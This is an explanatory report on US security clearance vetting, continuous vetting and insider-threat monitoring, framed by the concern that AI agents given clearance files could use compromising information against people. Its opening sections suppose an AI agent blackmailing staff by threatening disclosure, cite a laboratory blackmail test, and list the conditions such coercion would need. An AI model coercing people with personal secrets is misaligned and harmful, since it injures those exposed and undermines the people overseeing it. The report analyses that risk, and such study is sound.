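# AI agents that hold compromising information in security vetting and insider-threat monitoring

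## Security clearances, compromising information and AI agents

A security clearance is the US government's formal judgment that it can trust a person with classified information. Before deciding, officials collect facts about the person's debts, arrests, drug use, foreign relatives and mental health, and they keep collecting them for as long as the person stays in a sensitive job. The government also records what people do on classified networks to look for insiders who might leak or steal information.

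Officials now use AI to help sort the results. This work requires some AI systems to receive damaging personal information about cleared staff (the military, civilian and contractor personnel whom the government has judged eligible for classified access). The staff who run those systems can be among the people in the files. AI safety researchers worry in particular that an AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools instead of only answering questions, might use such information as leverage by threatening to disclose what it knows about someone unless that person changes a decision.

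### What a clearance is and who holds one

*Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide that the think tank RAND wrote for the government, distinguishes eligibility for access to classified material from access itself, which people tend to confuse. An adjudicator, the official who weighs the evidence, first decides whether someone is eligible. The person then gets access only if an agency has a job for them that requires classified material and they have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Someone who moves to a job that doesn't require classified material loses access but can stay eligible for a set period.

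The government investigates people more deeply for jobs in which they could do more harm. Agencies grade sensitive positions by the damage someone could cause by abusing them, on a scale that the government's fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics* simplifies as "significant or serious", "exceptionally grave" and "inestimable". The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, foreign travel and close associates. Investigators check the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know them well, then put everything into a single report. An adjudicator who took no part in the investigation reads the report and makes the decision, which is called the adjudication. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies add a polygraph or a psychological evaluation.

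The files cover millions of people. According to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, about 5.4 million people were eligible for classified access or a sensitive position in October 2022, and about 5 million of them belonged to the Defense Department or its contractors. The recruitment site ClearanceJobs put the eligible population at roughly 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, with only 2.2 to 2.4 million in jobs that gave them access. It presented those figures as the whole cleared workforce, but the chart behind them covers only the Defense Department, leaves out four of its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, and counts people who have left but remain eligible. An updated version of the chart appears in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).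 Even so, the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain, and more than half of the people whom the department has judged eligible are not currently using a clearance.

### Why the government collects its own people's secrets

Adjudicators across the government use one set of criteria, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also called Directive 4. Each of its thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, describes a concern, the conduct that could disqualify someone and the circumstances that could reduce that concern.

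Adjudicators consider many kinds of personal information. Under the financial guideline, they look at unpaid debts, unfiled tax returns, unexplained wealth and hidden gambling losses. The alcohol guideline covers binge drinking, whether or not a doctor has diagnosed a disorder. Any drug misuse counts, including misuse of prescription drugs. Adjudicators can also consider a stay in a psychiatric hospital, foreign relatives, living with someone who raises the risk of foreign pressure, and sexual behavior that is criminal, compulsive or indiscreet. They may not draw a negative inference from mental health counseling or sexual orientation alone.

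Adjudicators apply what the directive calls the whole-person concept, weighing favorable and unfavorable information together, and they resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. They consider nine factors when judging conduct, including how serious it was, how recent it was, and how old the person was at the time. The eighth factor is "the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation, or duress".

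Coercion is a stated concern in several of the individual guidelines, including those on foreign influence and sexual behavior. Guideline E, on personal conduct, is the plainest about it. It lists behavior that leaves a person open to exploitation by a foreign intelligence service "or other individual or group", and its first example is "activities which, if known, could affect the person's personal, professional, or community standing". That is close to a definition of blackmail material, and adjudicators have instructions to look for it.

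The government gathers derogatory information, the facts that count against a person's trustworthiness, for two reasons. Some facts bear on character, such as a string of drunk-driving convictions, which suggests poor judgment but is little use to a blackmailer because convictions are public. Other facts count because the person is hiding them and someone else might find out. A clearance file contains both kinds, but only the second is compromising in the ordinary sense, which is partly why adjudicators count it in a person's favor to have reported a problem voluntarily.

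Much of the material comes from the subjects themselves. Refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers normally leads to denial, whatever the truth would have been. Walsh and colleagues advise applicants to answer every question completely, even those that seem unrelated to the job, and warn that they can lose the clearance over an omission. An applicant with an embarrassing past therefore has a strong reason to disclose it in writing.

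GAO reports that in 2015 two intrusions into Office of Personnel Management systems compromised vetting files on more than 22 million federal employees and contractors. In the transcript of a 2024 hearing (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2026), Senator Marco Rubio attributes the hack to China. After such a breach, the fear is that a foreign intelligence service will use the stolen secrets against the people they concern. An AI system inside the vetting process would already have access to such secrets.

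### Who runs the system

Two officials set federal vetting policy. The Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, is also the Security Executive Agent, the office that issued Directive 4. In that role, the director sets clearance policy for the whole government and oversees how agencies investigate and adjudicate. The director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sets policy on the broader question of whether a person is fit for federal work or a position of public trust. Most people in national security jobs go through both kinds of vetting.

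The Performance Accountability Council ties the two together. An executive order created it in 2008 to carry out reforms across agencies, and it answers to the president. Its four principals are the two officials above, a deputy director of the White House budget office, who chairs it, and the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security. (The administration now uses the name Department of War for the Defense Department, so recent documents give the under secretary's title accordingly.)

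That under secretary oversees the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which took over the government's main investigations bureau from OPM in 2019. According to GAO, DCSA conducts about 95 percent of federal background investigations. *Personnel Vetting (PV)*, a DCSA fact sheet, puts the agency's share of national security clearance decisions at 85 percent and reports more than 2.6 million investigations and about 723,000 adjudications in fiscal 2025. The two percentages measure different stages, since many agencies let DCSA investigate their employees and then decide the cases themselves. About two dozen other bodies, including the CIA and the FBI, can also investigate. Still, a tool that DCSA adopted across its investigations would affect most new clearance files in the government.

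### From reinvestigation to continuous vetting

For decades the government checked a person thoroughly at the start and then again at long intervals. Senator Mark Warner told the 2024 hearing that this system dated from the 1940s and 1950s, when people with clearances tended to stay in one place for life, and that investigators did nearly all of the repeat checks on paper and in person. He described a five-year cycle, so someone who fell into serious debt a year after one review could go another four years before the next.

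The system also had long delays. By April 2018 the backlog was about 725,000 cases, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025), and Warner recalled that at the worst point a Top Secret clearance took around two years on average. GAO had added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programs in January 2018. In March the council's principals launched Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform of vetting rules and computer systems that was supposed to shorten investigations, make agencies' practice more consistent and let staff move between agencies without starting the vetting process again.

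Its central change was continuous vetting, in which automated checks run against public and government records while a person holds a position and produce an alert when they find something that may need review, such as an arrest. According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, staff first assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing, and then investigators gather facts and adjudicators decide. DCSA retired its periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, as reported in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for the third fiscal quarter.

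It is harder to tell whether the reform has made the government safer than whether it has changed the flow of information. Milancy Harris, then the acting under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, defended her own program in 2024 testimony, saying the department was spotting worrying behavior significantly sooner than before. In GAO's survey of 45 agencies, about half reported some improvement in managing risk as they took on new staff, and about a quarter saw no change. The council itself graded progress on risk management "Poor" in mid-2026, mainly because upgrades to continuous vetting were late.

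Investigators used to reopen a file every five years, but files now receive new records continuously, in a form that software can read. This creates more work than people can easily keep up with. The number of continuous vetting alerts awaiting investigation at DCSA rose from about 9,000 to 27,000 during the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the council's supplemental figures. This backlog gives the agency an obvious motive to automate.

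### Four kinds of automation

"AI" in official accounts of vetting can mean very different things, and most of them could not coerce anybody.

A rule applies a condition that people wrote in advance, for example by sending every case with an unfiled tax return to a human adjudicator. A scoring model, usually fitted to past cases, turns facts about a person into a number that analysts can use to decide which case to open first. A language-model assistant reads and writes text on request, for example to summarize an investigator's report. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, such as file search or messaging.

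The second-quarter edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) describes eVetting, a service that already adjudicates no-issue and low-risk cases automatically, using rules approved by the executive agents. By the third quarter, 39 agencies were using it, against a target of 68. This automation is consequential because it can grant eligibility without an adjudicator reading the case, but a fixed rule uses compromising information only to test whether a condition is met.

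Other uses are less clear. In June 2026 Mark Nehmer, an analytics and innovation chief at DCSA, told a conference that the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring a package of evidence to a human analyst. He said AI could cut parts of the vetting process from months to hours. Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) also reports that he did not specify which AI systems the agency would use. His description would fit a scoring model, a chain of calls to a language model, or an agent that searches for the evidence itself.

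Whether an AI system could coerce someone depends almost entirely on how it can communicate. A scoring model can harm someone by ranking them wrongly, but it cannot make an offer or a threat. An assistant could make a threat only in its reply to the user. An agent with a messaging tool could choose whom to write to and when.

### The question

In laboratory tests of AI blackmail, researchers have had to plant the compromising information themselves. In Anthropic's 2025 scenario, for instance, they put evidence of an executive's affair in the company email that the model would read. A skeptic can reasonably object that real companies seldom leave such information where an AI system will find it, and that a model's misuse of a planted secret is weak evidence of how models behave in ordinary deployments.

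An AI agent that works on security vetting files will routinely receive compromising information without anyone planting it. Investigators ask applicants for their secrets, applicants write them down, automated checks add to them, and the guidelines direct adjudicators to the ones that could expose a person to pressure. Other conditions would also have to hold before the agent could use this information against someone, so assessing the risk means identifying those conditions and checking how much evidence there is that any of them hold.

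Access to a clearance file may give an AI agent a person's secret, but it does not establish the other conditions for coercion. The agent would also need an aim of its own that a particular person was obstructing, and it would have to connect that person with the right file and have some way to reach them. The person would have to believe that the agent could carry out the threat, and that they would lose something through disclosure that they had not already lost by telling the investigators.

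## How continuous vetting gathers derogatory information

A clearance file begins with what the applicant wrote down, and continuous vetting adds to it for as long as the person is enrolled. Dana Ruiz, a fictional engineer, works for a defense contractor and holds a Secret clearance. The police arrest her for drunk driving, and later that year a hospital sends her overdue bill to a collection agency. Both facts can end up in her file, but by different routes.

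### Enrollment

Dana's employer's security office takes charge of her record in the Defense Information System for Security (DISS), the database where security officers look up clearance status. Software then tracks her enrollment in continuous vetting, which she does not apply for. Under DCSA's *Continuous Vetting updates with DISS release 14.5* (2026), a worker who leaves a security office stays enrolled for 45 days. If no other office has claimed them by then, the system changes their status to "unenrolled". When another office takes them on, if they are still eligible, the system enrolls them again without a new form.

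DCSA allows the 45 days to avoid gaps in vetting when people change jobs. A longer break does open a gap, because people who lose enrollment normally keep their eligibility. Someone who spent six months between jobs could remain eligible but have no automated checks run on them for most of that time.

Enrollment also creates a record. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) runs a checking system that agencies can subscribe to. For each enrolled person, the system stores the identifiers the software needs for its searches, the person's vetting status and the products of earlier investigations.

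The Defense Department keeps far more in its linked vetting databases. Its *Personnel Vetting Records System* (2018), a public notice about these databases, lists what they can contain, including mental health history, records of drug and alcohol use, tax return information, polygraph recordings, social media posts, information from monitoring a person's computer, and the criminal history of a spouse or live-in partner. The department may share these records with other agencies that vet staff, with intelligence agencies, and with contractors who need them to do government work. Dana's own employer is entitled to know only where her eligibility stands.

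### Record checks and fingerprints

Once Dana is enrolled, software searches for records about her. DCSA groups the checks under terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and eligibility, and it can run them at any time while she is eligible.

Her arrest could reach DCSA through an FBI service called Rap Back, short for Record of Arrest and Prosecution Back. The FBI keeps a person's fingerprints and compares them with others in its database, so it can send a notice when the person's criminal record changes, without anyone having to run a new search. If the police take Dana's prints and send them to the FBI, the match could alert DCSA before she tells her employer. If they don't take her prints, DCSA would have to learn of the arrest some other way.

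In February, DCSA (2026) announced that it would extend Rap Back from a pilot group to the wider contractor workforce. It planned to begin on April 1 with people whose prints it had on file from May 2018 onward, and then add those whose prints the FBI had on file from June 2010 onward. People with no prints on file come last, but DCSA has set no date for them, and their employers may have to pay for the fingerprinting. Employers must first give all cleared staff the FBI's written advisements and keep proof of this. Nobody has to sign anything, so DCSA could enroll someone who was emailed the advisements but never opened the email.

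Dana's hospital debt takes longer to show up because the Defense Department gets credit data from commercial credit-reporting companies. A credit check can find the debt only after a creditor or collection agency has reported it.

### From a match to an alert

According to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a guide on the recruitment site ClearedJobs.Net, DCSA's systems compare incoming database results with a list of thresholds. The software creates an alert and sends it to an analyst only when a result meets a threshold, such as a misdemeanor arrest within the past five years.

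The analyst has to check whether the record belongs to Dana, whether it meets the threshold, and whether it contains anything the clearance process has not already evaluated. A court record about a different Dana Ruiz should go no further. Software has already filtered the results, and this filtering is consequential because a result below the thresholds never becomes an alert.

An alert may leave a record even if it leads to no action. The Department of Defense lists "continuous vetting adverse information flags" among the entries its databases can hold.

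### Investigation and decision

Once the analyst validates the alert, investigators take over. For the arrest, they might get the police report and ask Dana for her account. They can also interview people who know her, and the results go into the file.

The follow-up can spread the information it concerns. Under the Department of Defense notice, an investigator may tell a source whom the investigation is about and explain its nature and purpose, as far as is necessary to get an answer. A neighbor who knew nothing about the arrest could roughly guess what had happened from the conversation.

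An adjudicator then decides whether Dana should keep her clearance. The analysts who validate alerts and the adjudicators used to work in separate parts of DCSA, but the agency merged those parts in April 2024, according to Executive Gov's *DCSA Combines 2 Personnel Vetting Mission Areas*.

The adjudicator can leave Dana's eligibility as it is, and DCSA says it also works with people to deal with a problem before it grows. In some cases it suspends or revokes the clearance. With one promptly reported arrest and no sign of a pattern, Dana would have a decent chance of keeping hers.

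The debt might cause Dana even less trouble. In Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce*, a DCSA official said that analysts want to know about bad debt when it happens so that they can understand the circumstances, such as unexpected medical bills. She said that an unpaid debt does not necessarily make someone a security risk. The debt and any explanation Dana gives would still become part of her vetting record.

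### How the checks expanded

The government began by running automated checks on a small group. *Transforming Federal Personnel Vetting* (2020), a partly redacted ODNI memo to agency heads, traces these checks to federal standards from 2012, which introduced continuous evaluation to supplement reinvestigations for the highest-risk positions. In 2017 an amended executive order extended the principle to everyone the government vets. The 2020 memo then let agencies stop reinvestigating national security staff if the agencies' continuous vetting met interim minimum standards.

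DCSA has rolled out the checks in stages that officials call maturity states, numbered 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0. When DCSA (2022) described the rollout in a one-page guide, it was already checking criminal and terrorism records, and state 1.5 would add suspicious financial activity and foreign travel. Dana's hospital bill would fall under credit, which DCSA lists as a separate check from suspicious financial activity.

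DCSA promoted state 1.25 with the case of an employee wanted for attempted murder and assault. The Department of War recounted that DCSA staff received an alert about the fugitive arrest warrant on July 31, 2021. Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports that William Lietzau, DCSA's director at the time, told reporters the agency had validated the alert five and a half years before the employee's next scheduled check. This is a single case chosen by the agency, but the agencies that GAO surveyed also named access to real-time information as the main benefit of the reform so far.

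State 2.0, the final version of continuous vetting, is years late. In 2021 DCSA aimed to reach it by October 1, 2023, according to DVIDS's *DCSA Enrolls U.S. Security Clearance Holders in Continuous Vetting Program*. The Performance Accountability Council now expects to move the national security population from 1.5 to 2.0 in fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. That date depends on new features in National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a computer system that is supposed to replace DCSA's older vetting software and has had its own schedule problems.

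In the 2020 memo, ODNI described a fully compliant program as one that uses both outside databases and an agency's own data, including user activity monitoring "where appropriate". ODNI also told agencies to coordinate continuous vetting with their personnel, counterintelligence and insider-threat offices. Under such a program, an agency could consider Dana's computer use at work in the same decision as her arrest.

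### The questionnaire comes back every five years

Record checks find what other people have written down about Dana, but DCSA still has to ask her about things only she knows. Smith (2026) reports in *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* that guidance from May 2026 requires all contractor staff in continuous vetting to submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level.

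Before continuous vetting, the department rechecked people every five to ten years, so some of them now fill in the form more often than they used to. The 2022 version of DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* opens its list of frequently asked questions with one about why the agency needs the form more often than before. The answer is that the government's two vetting policy chiefs require it.

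Another reason for the update is that automated checks work better with current personal details, and investigators lose less time looking for people who have moved. But Dana also has to account for herself again. If she has kept something out of the databases for five years, she now has to disclose it or leave it out of an official form.

DCSA is replacing the old form with a new Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, which has simpler questions and will eventually fill in some answers from earlier investigations. DCSA collected only a little over 300 of the new questionnaires in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council.

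Periodic reinvestigations had almost disappeared by the time DCSA retired them at the end of June 2026. The number of newly scheduled ones fell from 7,716 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 73 in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, according to a chart from the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA is still working through those that agencies had already ordered. Until new products are available, the council explains in its supplementary figures, agencies mainly use national security reinvestigations to resolve significant issues that come up under continuous vetting. Dana could still face one if her arrest led investigators to something worse.

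### Cases that software decides

A person makes the final decision about Dana's arrest, but eVetting may have originally cleared her automatically, using fixed rules. According to DCSA's *e-Adjudication*, the system covers Tier 1 investigations, the most basic kind, and Tier 3 investigations, which are used for Secret clearances.

In fiscal 2025, 34 agencies used the service to process 102,100 favorable adjudications, according to Knouff (2026) in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan*, a memo from OPM to agency personnel chiefs. Cases that do not meet the automated criteria go to human adjudicators, so the rules could have cleared Dana without anyone reading her file, but only a person could have refused her.

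OPM wants agencies to rely on eVetting more. Knouff told them that any decision not to use it should rest on "demonstrable data" rather than internal preferences. He also wrote that DCSA expected to begin automating preliminary determinations in fiscal 2026. These provisional decisions let people start work before their investigation is finished. As of the third quarter, the Performance Accountability Council still described momentum as limited until DCSA could scale up that tool.

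### How many people and how many alerts

The Performance Accountability Council reports that 78 percent of the people it counts were in continuous vetting in the third quarter of fiscal 2026, up from 72 percent three quarters earlier. That figure appears to cover the whole vetted workforce, including low-risk staff, to whom DCSA does not plan to offer continuous vetting until September 2027, so it does not necessarily mean that about a fifth of clearance holders are outside the checks. In its supplementary figures, the council describes the national security population, which includes clearance holders like Dana, as already enrolled in state 1.5.

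A second chart covers only "nonsensitive public trust" staff, who could damage confidence in the government by abusing their positions but could not harm national security. The share enrolled doubled over the same period, from 27 to 54 percent, with most of the increase in the final quarter. Agencies were supposed to have enrolled all of them by September 2025. The Performance Accountability Council has asked agencies to recount this group after recent cuts to the federal workforce and expects a smaller total, which would raise the enrolled share even if nobody new were enrolled.

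The council graded risk management "Poor", the second lowest of five grades, which means the goal is falling significantly short of its performance targets or delivery milestones. The reform's other three goals each got a "Fair".

The Performance Accountability Council also charts the number of alerts each quarter, separating "reported" alerts, which concern something that the person or somebody else had already told the government, from "actionable" alerts, which concern something not previously known. If Dana tells her security officer about the arrest before the alert arrives, the alert counts as reported. If she keeps quiet, it counts as actionable, and until it arrives someone could use the secret to pressure her.

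The term "actionable" is slightly misleading because it doesn't depend on how serious the matter is. A small debt is actionable if nobody reported it, but a felony arrest is not if the person reported it the next morning. An alert about a matter the person already reported can still require a lot of work if DCSA has not yet evaluated the disclosure.

Agencies don't seem to agree on what an alert is. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter, according to figures given to a federal advisory committee. The scale on the council's chart of DCSA alerts stops at 180,000, although DCSA's program is far larger. About 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled in it, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies some 3.8 million people. Homeland Security rated 92 percent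 of its alerts low risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, high risk.

The jump in DCSA's backlog from 9,000 to 27,000 covers only alerts that need what the agency calls issue resolution, meaning investigators have to follow them up. The Performance Accountability Council blames an influx of these cases for the growth in DCSA's total inventory of pending investigations, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the third quarter. By the council's own numbers, these cases can account for at most half of that growth. The council also mentions a surge of requests from the military and other agencies. In its main report, it puts the inventory at 121,000 in the same quarter, and it doesn't explain the difference between the two totals in either document.

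It isn't clear why the number of these cases tripled so fast. The quarter began on April 1, the day DCSA planned to start adding contractors to Rap Back, and more fingerprints on file should mean more arrest notices. That may have contributed, although the council does not link the two. The increase does not show that cleared staff were behaving worse.

### Wrong records and slow answers

A DISS software update that DCSA installed on January 22, 2026, caused the system to wrongly show people in the Defense Department's workforce as unenrolled from continuous vetting. DCSA corrected the statuses on January 28 and finished the repair with another release the next day, according to its *DISS Update* (2026). The notice describes a wrong status on security officers' screens, but does not report that the checks stopped running or how many people were affected.

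For about a week, a security officer who looked Dana up could have seen a record showing that nobody was vetting her, although DCSA was. The mistake would be harder to spot now because, since April, the system has automatically removed people from continuous vetting when they go too long without a security office. An officer who sees "unenrolled" could assume that this was the reason.

Delay is the more common complaint. At a meeting of the same advisory committee on September 2, 2026, LaToya Coleman, who runs enterprise security at the contractor ManTech, said unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. Dana could lose an assignment this way before any adjudicator decided anything about her. Jamison reported that Coleman asked for data on how long DCSA expects to take. DCSA's Tom Giancoli replied that the agency was collecting more information on how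 it manages and resolves alerts, and that it had trouble contacting some of the people who generate them.

Coleman also wanted DCSA to involve facility security officers, the contractor employees who manage their company's clearances, in resolving alerts. An officer could probably find Dana in an afternoon, but the officer also works for her employer and might have to learn what the alert was about in order to help resolve it.

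## How user activity monitoring and insider-threat hubs build a file

Record checks can show Dana Ruiz's debts and any arrests, but not what she types. If her employer sends her to a Navy office where she uses a classified network, monitoring software can record what she does on the computer. The Navy's insider-threat hub can then combine those recordings with her personnel, police and security records. Every defense component (a military service, defense agency or similar body) must run such a hub to look for insiders who might do harm.

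### The rules from 2011 to 2024

*Executive Order 13587* (2011), which President Barack Obama signed in October of that year, requires every agency that operates or uses a classified computer network to have a program to detect and prevent insider threats. The order also set up the National Insider Threat Task Force, chaired by the attorney general and the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it a year to write minimum standards for the executive branch. The programs may not try to detect or deter disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

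In a memorandum of November 21, 2012, the president sent agencies the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012). The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains each of the 26 standards. Agencies must monitor what users do on all their classified networks, which creates new information about people. Their security, counterintelligence, computer-security and personnel offices must also give insider-threat staff regular access to existing records.

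The technical requirements are in Directive 504 from the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets rules for government computers that handle national security information. The Defense Department cites a September 2021 version. *NITTF Technical*, the task force's list of technical bulletins, marks a 2016 version as unavailable for public release, so outsiders know the directive mainly through official summaries.

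The Defense Department applies all of this to its own workforce through Instruction 5205.16, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (Department of Defense, 2024). The instruction took effect on December 20, 2024, replaced a 2014 directive, and requires the head of each component to maintain a hub. It covers anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to the department's information, facilities, networks or other resources, so Dana would still count as an insider after she left defense work for good. The old directive covered only people whom the department had at some point found eligible for classified information or a sensitive position, but Congress widened the definition in a law for fiscal 2017.

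### What the software records

Directive 504 defines user activity monitoring (UAM) as the technical ability to observe and record what an individual does "at any time, on any device accessing U.S. Government information". The National Insider Threat Task Force's bulletin *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM* lists the minimum capabilities that every agency should have. The software must record keystrokes, capture the full content of applications such as email and chat, take images of the screen, and track documents after their name or location has changed ("file shadowing"). The agency must also be able to attribute the data to a specific user.

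The task force's 2024 guide gives the same list, except that it replaces attribution with the ability to set alerts. It also includes file contents among the things UAM captures. Some agencies use tools that let an analyst watch a person's screen almost live.

Agencies also keep ordinary audit logs of events such as logons, print jobs and changes to permissions. An analyst might learn from an audit log that Dana printed a file at 9:14 p.m. With UAM, the analyst could also read the file, the chat message she typed while it printed, and whatever else was open on her screen. Some of that will be private and unrelated to security. The task force warns that UAM data often include information that could damage a person's reputation, and agencies must give access only to staff who need it.

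Dana has signed an acknowledgment, as all cleared staff must, that the agency may monitor employees on any of its networks, classified or not, and may use what it finds against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Banners on the network repeat the warning.

The analysts who review the recordings may work for a different agency. The Department of Justice's *Insider Threat Monitoring and Analytics* service offers other federal agencies the monitoring software and real-time monitoring by Justice Department analysts. Agencies that use a classified network they don't own depend on a written agreement under which the owner runs the software and shares the results.

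### From a trigger to a record

No analyst could read everything a workforce types, so hubs rely on triggers. A trigger is a set of conditions that software checks against a stream of activity. When the conditions are met, the software produces an alert. The Navy hub might set a trigger for anyone who prints more than 100 pages late in the evening.

If Dana does that, an analyst first has to establish what happened, perhaps by looking at screen images from around the time of the print job and checking other records for an innocent explanation. If the matter still looks worrying enough, the hub can open a preliminary inquiry and eventually refer it to criminal or counterintelligence investigators, including the FBI. It can send lesser problems to the personnel office or an employee assistance program.

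The hub must document each matter and how it responded, even when nothing comes of the matter. The task force describes the resulting case files as sensitive and valuable, because analysts can use them to interpret later behavior. If Dana set off the same trigger two years later, the analyst could start by reading the file from the first time.

It is less clear how long the recordings are kept. DTEX, which sells monitoring software, tells customers that Directive 504 requires them to keep the data for at least five years. The task force's public bulletin on the directive doesn't give a retention period.

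### Classified and unclassified networks

UAM is compulsory on classified networks. Under Instruction 5205.16, this includes classified systems that contractors run with government authorization.

The rules for unclassified networks are looser. Directive 504 covers unclassified networks that hold information about weapons systems or military operations, but the national minimum standards do not specifically require agencies to monitor unclassified networks. Some agencies monitor them anyway because it helps explain odd behavior elsewhere. The defense instruction directs components to use "cyber monitoring capabilities" on unclassified systems based on their own priorities and risk assessments. That phrase is broader than UAM, and a component could plausibly comply without recording keystrokes.

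In August 2023 the office of the under secretary for intelligence and security issued a memo halting the UAM program on the department's main unclassified network. The 2024 instruction "incorporates and cancels" the memo but does not state whether the program has resumed. So whether anyone records Dana's keystrokes when she writes an unclassified email probably depends on which component she works for. This matters for her privacy because people presumably deal with their banks, doctors and families more often on an unclassified computer than on a classified one.

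### What a hub can draw on

Instruction 5205.16 lists 14 kinds of source for the hubs. The last covers any other commercial or government data that the component's senior insider-threat official considers necessary and appropriate. The Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2019) gives a better idea of what the files can contain. It is a public notice about the records that the hubs and DITMAC, the department's central insider-threat analysis center, may keep. The notice was still current in August 2026, according to the department's list, *DoW-Wide SORNs*.

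| Source | Examples of what a hub may hold |
|---|---|
| User activity monitoring | Keystrokes, screen images, the content of emails and chats |
| Personnel offices | Performance reviews, disciplinary files, counseling statements, payroll records, discrimination complaints |
| Law enforcement | Incident reports, witness statements, investigation records |
| Inspectors general | Investigation records, sometimes only with a senior official's approval |
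| Security offices | Clearance investigations, polygraph reports, security violations, foreign travel and contacts |
| Public and commercial data | Arrests, bankruptcies, liens, property records, public social media posts |

The instruction also has a category called "agency-specific information", which includes UAM data, internal misconduct investigations, security incidents, and reports people make about themselves or each other. Dana's own report of her arrest could reach the hub this way. Other material comes from staff whose job is to prevent violence and self-harm, and from command climate assessments, which examine conditions within a unit.

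Under the notice, a hub may hold a component's substance abuse and mental health records only if the person is undergoing law enforcement action or presents an identifiable imminent threat. Elsewhere, the notice mentions mental health history from a clearance questionnaire without that restriction. Social media posts don't count as public if someone would have to log in to the person's private account to see them. For calls on government telephones, the notice mentions the numbers, dates and times, but not the content.

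Some offices can also resist requests for information. The Defense Department's inspector general sets the procedures for requesting its sensitive information. The task force describes programs in which a higher official settles the dispute if an inspector general or the head of an employee assistance program refuses a request.

Dana may never learn what is in the hub's file. The Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; Implementation* (2016) exempts these records from the provisions that normally let people see government files about themselves and ask for corrections.

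### How minor items become a sensitive profile

One evening Dana prints a 140-page manual and sets off the trigger. The Navy analyst who takes the alert spends an afternoon looking for an explanation and finds four other things:

- Badge records show that she has left the building at 3 p.m. every Thursday for three months.
- In a chat message from the same evening, she asks a colleague not to mention her Thursdays to anyone.
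- A continuous vetting alert shows her arrest for drunk driving.
- According to a public court record, her former husband has asked for sole custody of their son.

None of the four records would be much use to a blackmailer on its own. Dana has already reported the arrest, the custody case is public, and plenty of people leave work early. Together, though, the records suggest that she is having weekly treatment for a drinking problem and hiding it from her former husband while a judge decides who gets their son. She never told the hub that, and it isn't written in any of the records. It is also a guess, since she might spend her Thursdays with a physical therapist or at job interviews.

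Dana's supervisor confirms that she printed the manual because she needed it for a review the next morning, and the analyst closes the alert. But if the analyst wrote the theory about her Thursdays into the case notes, it would stay in the hub's files long after the alert was closed.

Hubs exist to make this kind of connection. The task force argues that insider-threat information is most valuable when analysts combine it, because they can then see patterns that no single source would reveal. Combining records can also help the person concerned. A transfer or change of duties in a personnel file may explain behavior that looked suspicious in the monitoring data, and the hub can then drop the matter without an inquiry.

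Too many things can look relevant. The U.S. *Marine Corps Insider Threat Program* page refers to about 130 potential risk indicators and warns that people who show them are not necessarily doing anything wrong. With that many indicators, most people going through a divorce or a bad year would probably match several.

### When a case goes to DITMAC

The Secretary of Defense approved creating DITMAC after a contractor with a Secret clearance shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in September 2013. This helps explain why the hubs look for signs of distress and violence as well as leaks.

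A hub must report a case to DITMAC when it meets at least one of 13 thresholds, which the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) reproduces as the department issued them in December 2016. Many describe fairly definite events or conduct:

- a serious threat to life or to a critical defense capability
- support for sabotage, treason or sedition
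- suspected espionage or undisclosed foreign ties
- crimes involving violence, weapons or loss of life
- unauthorized disclosure of protected information
- a suspicious death or unexplained disappearance
- mishandling of protected information
- misuse of information technology
- support for or contact with terrorists
- support for or contact with criminal groups
- loss, suspension or denial of a clearance for any of the other reasons

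The remaining two thresholds require more judgment. The personal conduct threshold covers lying to clearance investigators and any pattern of two or more incidents, close together in time, that casts doubt on someone's judgment or honesty. The behavioral threshold includes conduct that is "bizarre" or "anti-social" and explicitly covers information from UAM. Seeking mental health counseling does not by itself meet the behavioral threshold.

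Dana's arrest probably wouldn't meet any of the thresholds, because drunk driving alone is not a violent crime. A second incident soon afterward could create a reportable pattern. The department can revise the thresholds, but the Marine Corps was still referring its staff to them in August 2026.

Hubs have reported unevenly. The inspector general's auditors reviewed 215 incidents from five hubs and concluded that 200 met a reporting threshold, but the hubs had not reported 85 of those. The unreported incidents included cases of murder, rape and terroristic threats. The hubs took between one day and more than two years to report the cases they did report. The auditors did not choose the incidents at random and deliberately included some unreported ones, so the figures don't show how often hubs miss cases in general.

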